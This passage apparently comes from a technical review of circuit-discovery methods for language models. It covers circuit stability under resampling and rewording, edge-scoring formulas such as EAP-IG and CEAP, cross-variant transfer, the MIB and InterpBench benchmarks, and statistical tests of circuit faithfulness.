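Redundancy is the most likely reason so many circuits work. As in the toy model of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC keeps only one of two edges that can each perform the task, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. The resulting circuits differ in structure, although the full model has both edges and may use both on every prompt.

If this is right, the edges that vary between conditions should be less important. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by ranking all edges with EAP-IG, which ACDC does not use. They divided each edge's rank by the size of the ACDC circuit, so an edge with a ratio below 1 would also be in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. The median ratio was 0.39 to 0.50 for edges in the universal core and 1.1 to 3.3 for edges found in only one condition, so EAP-IG would have left out most of the edges that distinguish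 the circuits.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives independent evidence of redundancy in one of these models, Pythia-1B. The researchers resample-ablated single attention heads on a million tokens of the model's training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that other components changed their contributions and partly compensated for the ablated head. Removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Similar results held across model sizes and families. *The Hydra Effect* calls such compensation surprising because models never have layers ablated in normal use, so spare capacity that helps only under ablation looks like a waste of parameters.

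Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Rohweder and colleagues, who argue that training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive power over several components. These components may all contribute a little during normal operation, as the 20 later heads do in the example with head A, rather than act only as backups when another component fails.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), however, presents evidence that some apparent self-repair on the indirect-object task comes from heads that already oppose the main ones in the unablated model, rather than from a backup route. Suppose the main heads add 4 to the right name's logit and an opposing head subtracts half of whatever they add, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the main heads removes their 4 but also the opposing 2, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. Someone who expected a drop of 4 might conclude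 that a backup had taken over, even though no other head has started adding to that logit. *The Hydra Effect* and the studies that followed it make backup routes plausible in Pythia, but a smaller drop than expected doesn't prove that one exists.

The copying circuits can't be completely separate routes. If they were, ablating one would leave the others to do the task, and accuracy would not have fallen to zero. The results fit a model with an indispensable common part and many interchangeable connections around it. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard unstable extraction and the existence of several sufficient circuits as established, but say that their results don't prove the model has multiple independent pathways. Testing this would require targeted ablations of several circuits, for example removing the edges that only one circuit uses and checking whether the model then depends more on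 the edges that only another uses.

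## The same task, sampled or worded differently

Bayat Makou and colleagues could interpret the low overlap between circuits for rare and common words because they had also compared repeated extractions for the same words. Most comparisons between tasks lack such a baseline. Three studies from 2026 show how much a circuit can change when the task stays the same but the prompt sample, wording or search settings change.

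### New samples of the same prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's importance is an average over prompts, so a new sample can move edges above or below the cut-off. The paper reports activation patching on every edge for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

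Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average has a standard error of 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. That is enough to tell an important edge from a useless one, but not to rank edges of similar importance, which are common near a circuit's cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. They drew 100 bootstrap samples by picking prompts from the original data with replacement. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average edge IoU between circuits, with the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers) in brackets.

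| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |
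| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. The first two columns are hard to reconcile, though. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, yet the bootstrap overlaps are much lower, and Llama's error on IOI is 66% instead of 15%. The original and newly generated datasets probably also differ in size or content, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

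Some of these circuits also fail to reproduce the model's behavior. The Llama circuits for subject–verb agreement give a different answer from the model on about three quarters of prompts, so we can learn little from their overlap about how the model handles agreement. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small is no more informative. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings on that task, almost every setting returned a circuit with a single edge. A single edge can connect the input to the output only by bypassing every head and MLP block.

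Changing the settings could alter a circuit almost completely with little change in its error. On Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, six of seven settings gave errors of 19% or 20%, but one of those six circuits had 10 edges and shared only three with the 28-edge reference circuit, an IoU of 0.086. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a 5-edge and a 20-edge circuit shared one edge and had errors of 10% and 11%. These circuits are suspiciously small, since Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650. Circuit error measures only whether two answers match, which may be a lenient test.

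The corrupted input also affects which circuit is found. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

### Noise that comes from the formulas

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when a new sample of prompts is used, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

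They trace part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG scores an edge. Because it multiplies the total change in the edge's signal by an average slope, every step from the corrupted to the clean input gets equal weight, even if the signal hardly moves in one step and jumps in the next. Their own method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), weights each slope by the change in the signal during that step:

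**score = Σ (slope at step k) · (signal at step k + 1 − signal at step k)**

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Two edges contribute separately to the output, and the input moves from corrupted to clean in three steps.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in signal at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slope at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |
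| EAP-IG score | 1.67 × 0.67 = 1.11 | 3 × 0.33 = 1.00 |
| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1.00 |

EAP-IG ranks A first, although B has the larger effect. Most of A's signal changes during the step when the output is insensitive to it, and the average slope doesn't show this. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks the edges correctly when their contributions are additive.

They tested CEAP on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in four models. For each task, they compared the circuits found from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges along a path that the model no longer follows once the other edges are ablated. High overlap is easy to achieve on its own, since a method that returned the same edges for every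 task would have a perfect IoU.

Wu and colleagues regard sample-wise variance as largely harmless. Extreme scores on single prompts come mostly from dividing by a tiny number, as with the IOI circuit. Their new finding is that such scores remain even when every prompt gets its own circuit of the same size. When the full model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than usual but the minor ones only a little more, so a fixed number of edges captures a larger share of the response. On prompts with a weak response, the omitted edges account for a larger share.

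Wu and colleagues recommend summing the responses over all prompts before dividing, which gives weak prompts less weight but doesn't remove this variance. Their explanation accounts for extreme ratios, but it doesn't explain the cases uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, in which the IOI circuit confidently predicted the wrong name, because those were measured with KL divergence, which involves no such division.

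### Templates that produce different circuits

Variance from rephrasing prompts is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups that followed the templates used to write the prompts. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They also depended on the template for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

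The agreement templates differ in structure as well as wording. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to use the number of the first noun after six more words. Wu and colleagues ran each prompt's circuit on the other prompt. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

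| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and an IoU of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges. Even so, the second prompt's circuit scores about three quarters as high as the first prompt's own circuit.

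Wu and colleagues may overstate the result when they describe the −0.22 as a circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The corrupted version of the second prompt ends in "parents", which takes the other verb form, so a borrowed circuit that passed on nothing would probably also produce a negative score. They don't report the corrupted prompt's score, which would show whether this explains the result.

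They argue that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* goes further and calls it impossible. But the number of circuits need not grow with the number of templates. GPT-2 small's agreement prompts formed only two main groups, and the stronger claim would need evidence that new templates keep adding new groups.

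Training models with most of their weights set to zero didn't make the circuits for different templates overlap more. When the task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits had an average IoU of 0.31 to 0.34 in these sparse models and 0.37 to 0.38 in ordinary ones.

### One variant's circuit on another

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) systematically ran circuits from different templates on each other's prompts. They used 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding (the prompt lists what is in each box and the model must name the contents of one) and sequence completion (the model continues a repeated list). The variants differed in the number of items, the sentence structure or the vocabulary.

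They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges for each task variant, and compared only variants that differ in a single respect. A transfer fails if a circuit found on one variant is less faithful on another than that variant's own circuit, by more than a noise floor. They set the floor by resampling the 200 test prompts and measuring how much an unchanged circuit's score varied.

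| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer was by far the most common result, and the difference between directions could be large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last-box circuit. The last-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues count this second transfer as a success because they treat only shortfalls as failures, although a score above 1 is itself a warning sign.

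Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. The failures range from severe to slight. In Qwen, the third-box circuit scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth box, against 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. But the eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, against 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit, a gap just above the noise floor. None of the seven pairs scored close to zero in both directions, as two unrelated tasks did in Llama, where the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

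### When a circuit already fails on its own variant

Poor transfer suggests a different mechanism only if each circuit works on the prompts used to find it. Rai and colleagues repeated part of the study with EAP and, for IOI in GPT-2 small, with activation patching. One of the seven failing pairs allows a comparison of all three methods. In that pair, the usual prompts contain first names, while the letter prompts have "Person X" and "Person Y" and end in "gave a drink to Person", so the model has to supply a letter.

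| Search method | Names: own circuit | Names: letter circuit | Letters: own circuit | Letters: name circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Activation patching | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Six of the seven edge attribution patching (EAP) circuits for variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, and the worst scored −0.85. The circuit for names recovers almost none of the behaviour on name prompts, and the circuit for letters does better on them. The EAP circuits therefore provide no evidence about mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues say the same of differences between such circuits.

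Their main results don't have this problem because they come from EAP-IG, whose circuits all scored above 0.3 on their own variants, with a median of 0.90. Activation patching also gave larger shortfalls than EAP-IG in both directions, even though its circuits scored better on their own prompts. A failed search therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between names and letters. Switching from names to letters may also change more than the vocabulary, because both letters have already followed the word "Person" in the prompt. The model could use that repetition to find candidate answers, which it can't do with ordinary IOI prompts.

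Transfer can also look better than it is when a variant's own circuit is weak, because a circuit from another variant can match its score without explaining much of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuit for passive IOI sentences scored only 0.52 on its own prompts, while the circuit for sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85 on those same prompts.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

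A search that averages over a mixed dataset can also combine two mechanisms in a circuit with a good faithfulness score, which a researcher could mistake for a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama with an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both tasks' circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

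They propose grouping the prompts first and then finding a circuit for each group, instead of deciding in advance which prompts belong to one task. Their version of this works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering method.
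4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, it put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant, although the researchers had set the number of groups. In four of these pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed the pattern in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

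Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, because the clustering is based only on which edges matter. It could separate prompts whose circuits use different edges for the same computation, as in the word-frequency study. Running each group's circuit on the other groups is therefore essential to the method.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence fits more than one value of it. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to circuits, citing their group's earlier argument that incompatible explanations of a network can satisfy the usual criteria equally well.

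A tiny network makes this concrete. Suppose that four heads carry the answer and the output is right whenever at least two of them deliver it. There are 16 possible sets of heads, few enough to check them all:

- Five sets have fewer than two heads and fail.
- Eleven sets have two or more heads and are fully faithful.
- Six of these eleven have exactly two heads, so none of the six can lose a head and still work.

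A search for the smallest faithful circuit could return any of these six pairs of heads. Any two of the pairs share at most one head, and their IoU averages 0.27. With more prompts, the search might return the same pair every time because that pair scores slightly higher on average, but the other five would still pass every test that it passed.

All six circuits would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because removing a circuit's two heads from the model leaves two others that can perform the task. Only the set of all four heads is complete. In Niels and Iván's example, though, even completeness and minimality together didn't single out one circuit.

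In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits found on different bootstrap samples sometimes cluster around several values. Méloux and colleagues infer that the search switches between distinct circuits, which they see as a sign of non-identifiability. Pruning might produce a similar pattern, since losing one edge can remove a whole branch of a circuit.

### What to report with an overlap score

Interpreting the overlap between two tasks' circuits requires at least two reference points. The lower one is the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share p of a model's edges have an IoU of about p/(2 − p), or 0.026 when p is 5%. The upper one is the overlap between circuits for the same task. Rai and colleagues split a variant's prompts in half, found a circuit for each half, and got an IoU of 0.58.

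The circuits for names and letters in GPT-2 small have an IoU of 0.30, about halfway between the IoU expected by chance and the IoU from repeating the same search. The median IoU for the seven pairs that failed both ways is 0.45, about three quarters of the way from chance to a repeat.

However, one baseline can't serve every task and model. Two IOI variants in Llama had an IoU of 0.86, far above the supposed ceiling of 0.58. Half-sized samples may also make the baseline too low, because fewer prompts give noisier edge scores. The repeated extractions should use the same model, search settings, circuit size and number of prompts as the comparison they calibrate. Méloux and colleagues recommend using bootstrap samples for these extractions and reporting the average overlap between the circuits and the variation in their error.

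Transfer scores also need repeated extractions. The noise floor that Rai and colleagues used accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. A second circuit for the same variant, found from fresh prompts, might also score a few points lower than the first. Without repeated extractions, we can't rule out that the 6-point shortfall between the eighth and fourth boxes is ordinary variation between extractions.

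## Benchmarks and statistical tests that try to fix the score

Faithfulness scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers test circuits in different ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks ranks methods for finding circuits. (The other ranks methods for locating a particular concept inside a model.)

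### One test for every method

The circuit track covers four tasks:

- indirect objects (IOI)
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy and a challenge part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task.

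Each prompt has fixed corrupted partners, so nobody can raise a score by choosing a more lenient corruption. Researchers submit either an importance score for every edge or nine circuits of prescribed sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark ablates everything outside each circuit by substituting values from the corrupted prompt, using test data that the researchers haven't seen. For IOI, these data contain new names and objects. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole nodes reach the size limit quickly.

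Faithfulness, f, is the normalised score, with 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use this number for two purposes. Some want the parts that help the model do the task, and others want every part with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They therefore summarise the scores at all sizes in two ways:

**CPR = ∫ f(k) dk**

**CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk**

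The share of edges in the circuit, k, runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

Three invented methods show how the measures differ.

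| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Outperforms the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Finds nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The method with by far the best CPR produces circuits that favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, but its CMD is close to that of the useless method. The two measures differ only in how they count overshoot. If a curve never rises above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR.

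But the two published scores for a method usually describe different circuits. Mueller and colleagues pick edges by signed score for CPR, which favours helpful edges, and by absolute score for CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. No single series of circuits could have both scores, because a CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85.

### What the area rewards

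Random circuits score close to 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD for most tasks, the same as the useless method in the invented example. This is probably because they recover almost nothing at any size up to 50%, and their CPR of 0.25 comes from the line drawn between the 50% circuit and the full model.

The same arithmetic gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely at every size up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as several leading methods on GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, so a method could fail at the sizes they cared about and still score very well. Publishing the whole curve would reveal the failure.

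*MIB* presents CMD as the measure for researchers who want to explain the full algorithm, including its harmful parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a method can get a worse CMD by correctly identifying harmful parts. This can happen with the seven heads from an earlier example, where six heads each add 1 to the logit difference and one subtracts 2. One method ranks the harmful head first, which is correct by size of effect, and another wrongly ranks it last.

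| Heads kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful head first | 0% | −50% | −25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Harmful head last | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% | 150% | 100% | 0.39 |

The correct ranking gets the worse score because the harmful head enters the circuit before the heads that outweigh it. This may matter less in a large model, since the strongest edges all enter within the first few per cent, where the area is small. But then ranking those edges correctly also does little to improve the CMD score.

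### Training models to contain a known circuit

A benchmark can also score circuits by overlap if it includes a model whose circuit is known. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a search method tuned on them might fail on ordinary models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. Of these algorithms, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is a simplified IOI circuit with three steps: find the repeated name, pass on its position, and raise the logits of all other names.

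Their training procedure extends an earlier one called interchange intervention training:

1. Assign each node of the known circuit to a part of the new transformer, and leave the remaining parts unassigned.
2. Run both models on one input, but give a node and its assigned part the values they take on another input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the known model's.
3. Replace the value of an unassigned part in the same way. Penalise the transformer if its output is no longer correct.
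4. Train it to give the right output without any replacement as well.

When Gupta and colleagues used the earlier method, which lacked step 3, some unassigned parts influenced the answer. With step 3, they trained their 16 main models until every replacement in their validation data had the intended result. The finished models' weights are also distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained transformers than a compiled model's weights are.

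Whether these circuits are correct depends on the ablation, as with the position edge in X-Proportion, because step 3 lets an unassigned part make the same contribution on every input. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only parts in the known circuit mattered, but under zero ablation some parts outside it mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

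Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on the 16 models by the area under the ROC curve for edges (AUROC). ACDC clearly outperformed the original, node-based version of Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equally good when Conmy and colleagues compared them mainly on circuits found by hand. EAP did poorly. Its gradients were very small, possibly because the models had been trained to perfection, but this didn't seem to hurt EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP with integrated gradients and ACDC and conclude that it is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 models, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

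Each InterpBench model is tiny and implements one algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat finding the circuit in these small models as a minimum requirement for trusting a method on a large one.

### Whether the two kinds of score rank methods alike

Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model in the style of InterpBench, with six layers of four heads each, and scored circuits in it by AUROC. The table compares those scores with the results for IOI in two ordinary models.

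| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
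| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Hanna and colleagues introduced the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. The other version blends the activations of each layer separately and takes longer. Uniform Gradient Sampling, from Li and Janson, learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Information flow routes use no ablation and keep an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input.

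Across the ten methods, excluding random circuits, the rank correlation between AUROC and CMD is about zero for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for Qwen. Activation patching accounts for much of the difference. It has the best CMD in GPT-2 small but is worse than random at recovering the known circuit. Without it, the correlation for GPT-2 small rises to about 0.35. Activation patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also ignores how edges interact. Its poor results may therefore be weak evidence about AUROC itself.

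These correlations compare overlap in one model with faithfulness in others, so they can't show whether the two scores disagree for a particular circuit. Later work computed both scores on the same InterpBench models and found that the worse circuit sometimes gets the better faithfulness score.

The three EAP rows that differ only in ablation are more informative. On GPT-2 small, searching with corrupted prompts gives a CMD of 0.03, about a tenth of the value for mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the benchmark's evaluation also uses corrupted prompts. On the model with a known circuit, however, searching with corrupted prompts gives a lower AUROC than the other two ablations. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that much of the CMD advantage comes from using the same ablation as the evaluation.

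CPR and CMD sometimes rank methods differently. On the multiple-choice task in Llama, node attribution with integrated gradients has the best CPR, 1.87, but a CMD of 0.33. EAP with corrupted prompts has the best CMD, 0.09, and a CPR of 1.00. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average across all tasks on both measures.

### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of a workshop competition in which three teams submitted eight new methods. The best method in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The team started edge pruning from EAP-IG scores.

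Nikankin and colleagues changed how a circuit is built from edge scores. They resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and filled the rest by absolute score. They selected edges with an optimisation program instead of greedily.

These are averages over three cases for which both teams submitted results: IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Qwen, and multiple choice in Qwen.

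| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.043 | 1.55 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.030 | 1.41 |
| Averaged scores | 0.030 | 1.83 |
| Edge selection | 0.037 | 1.55 |

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues report the best overall result on both measures. Their lead on CPR is clear, but on CMD their method is level with one of the original baselines in these three cases, and edge selection beats it in two of them. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the measure.

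Differences of 0.01 in CMD are probably too small to interpret. Arad and colleagues say all their scores come from the private test data, but their baseline scores are identical to those in the main results of *MIB*. *MIB* reports slightly different scores for its private data, so some of the small gaps between old and new methods could come from different test prompts.

New methods can also fail badly on particular tasks. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, their method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. Edge selection had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Arad and colleagues report no AUROC for any of the new methods, so we can't tell whether the improvements in CPR brought the circuits closer to a known mechanism.

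### Testing a single circuit

*MIB* compares search methods and doesn't say whether a particular circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed that question with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. They allow anything between 40% and 60%.
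- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. To judge an edge, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times or at least a thousand, depending on the circuit. An edge is unnecessary if the evidence shows that removing it doesn't have a larger effect than removing 90% of these random edges.

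They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences in a small transformer. For example, it supplies "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
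| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, but the test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that is 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass, although it describes the model far worse.

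Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data didn't provide enough evidence of a fault, and a small sample may miss a real one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests do so.

The minimality results matter for overlap scores. Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first and found that they could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A search method that found exactly the reduced Greater-Than circuit would have an edge IoU of only about 0.5 with the published one, so it would seem to have missed half of the mechanism.

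### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues also devised two less strict tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. They build each random circuit from paths that connect the input to the output, because randomly chosen edges are usually disconnected.

In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits passed when the random circuits contained 30% of the edges. So the published circuits are far better than chance, although most fall short of the ideal.

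The other lenient test, partial necessity, is whether ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuit's edges from outside the circuit being tested, but the Docstring circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model.

They then enlarged the random circuits and found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating just the published circuit. This happened when they ablated using corrupted prompts but not when they used zeros, so they warn against judging a circuit by this kind of damage alone.

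A likely explanation is spoofing. When only the circuit's signals come from the corrupted prompt, they are inconsistent with the clean signals around them. This may move the output further from normal than running the whole model on the corrupted prompt, where all the signals are consistent.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

To measure spoofing on IOI, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that does the least harm. They call this method optimal ablation and define the constant as follows:

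**a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with a inserted, full model)**

L is the loss, and the average is over the task's prompts. Li and Janson initialize the constant to the component's mean output, then optimize it by gradient descent.

They prove that no ablation that removes all information about the prompt can give a lower average loss than inserting a*, the constant that minimizes that loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the ablation inserts the constant a. Resample ablation with a randomly drawn prompt inserts various values, so its loss is an average of g over those values and can't be lower than g(a*), the minimum of g. For example, if g is 2, 3 and 4 for three equally likely values, resampling gives a loss of 3, while always inserting the first value gives 2. Zero and mean ablation each insert one particular constant, so they can't do better than a* either.

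This proof doesn't cover ablation with a matched corrupted prompt, because the inserted value still depends on the original prompt. Li and Janson regard matched ablation as the best of the earlier methods, but it requires suitable pairs of prompts for each task, which may be impossible to design for some tasks. On IOI, optimal ablation ranked the components of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order as matched ablation did (rank correlation 0.91). The correlation with matched ablation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation may therefore provide much of the benefit of matched prompts without the work of designing them.

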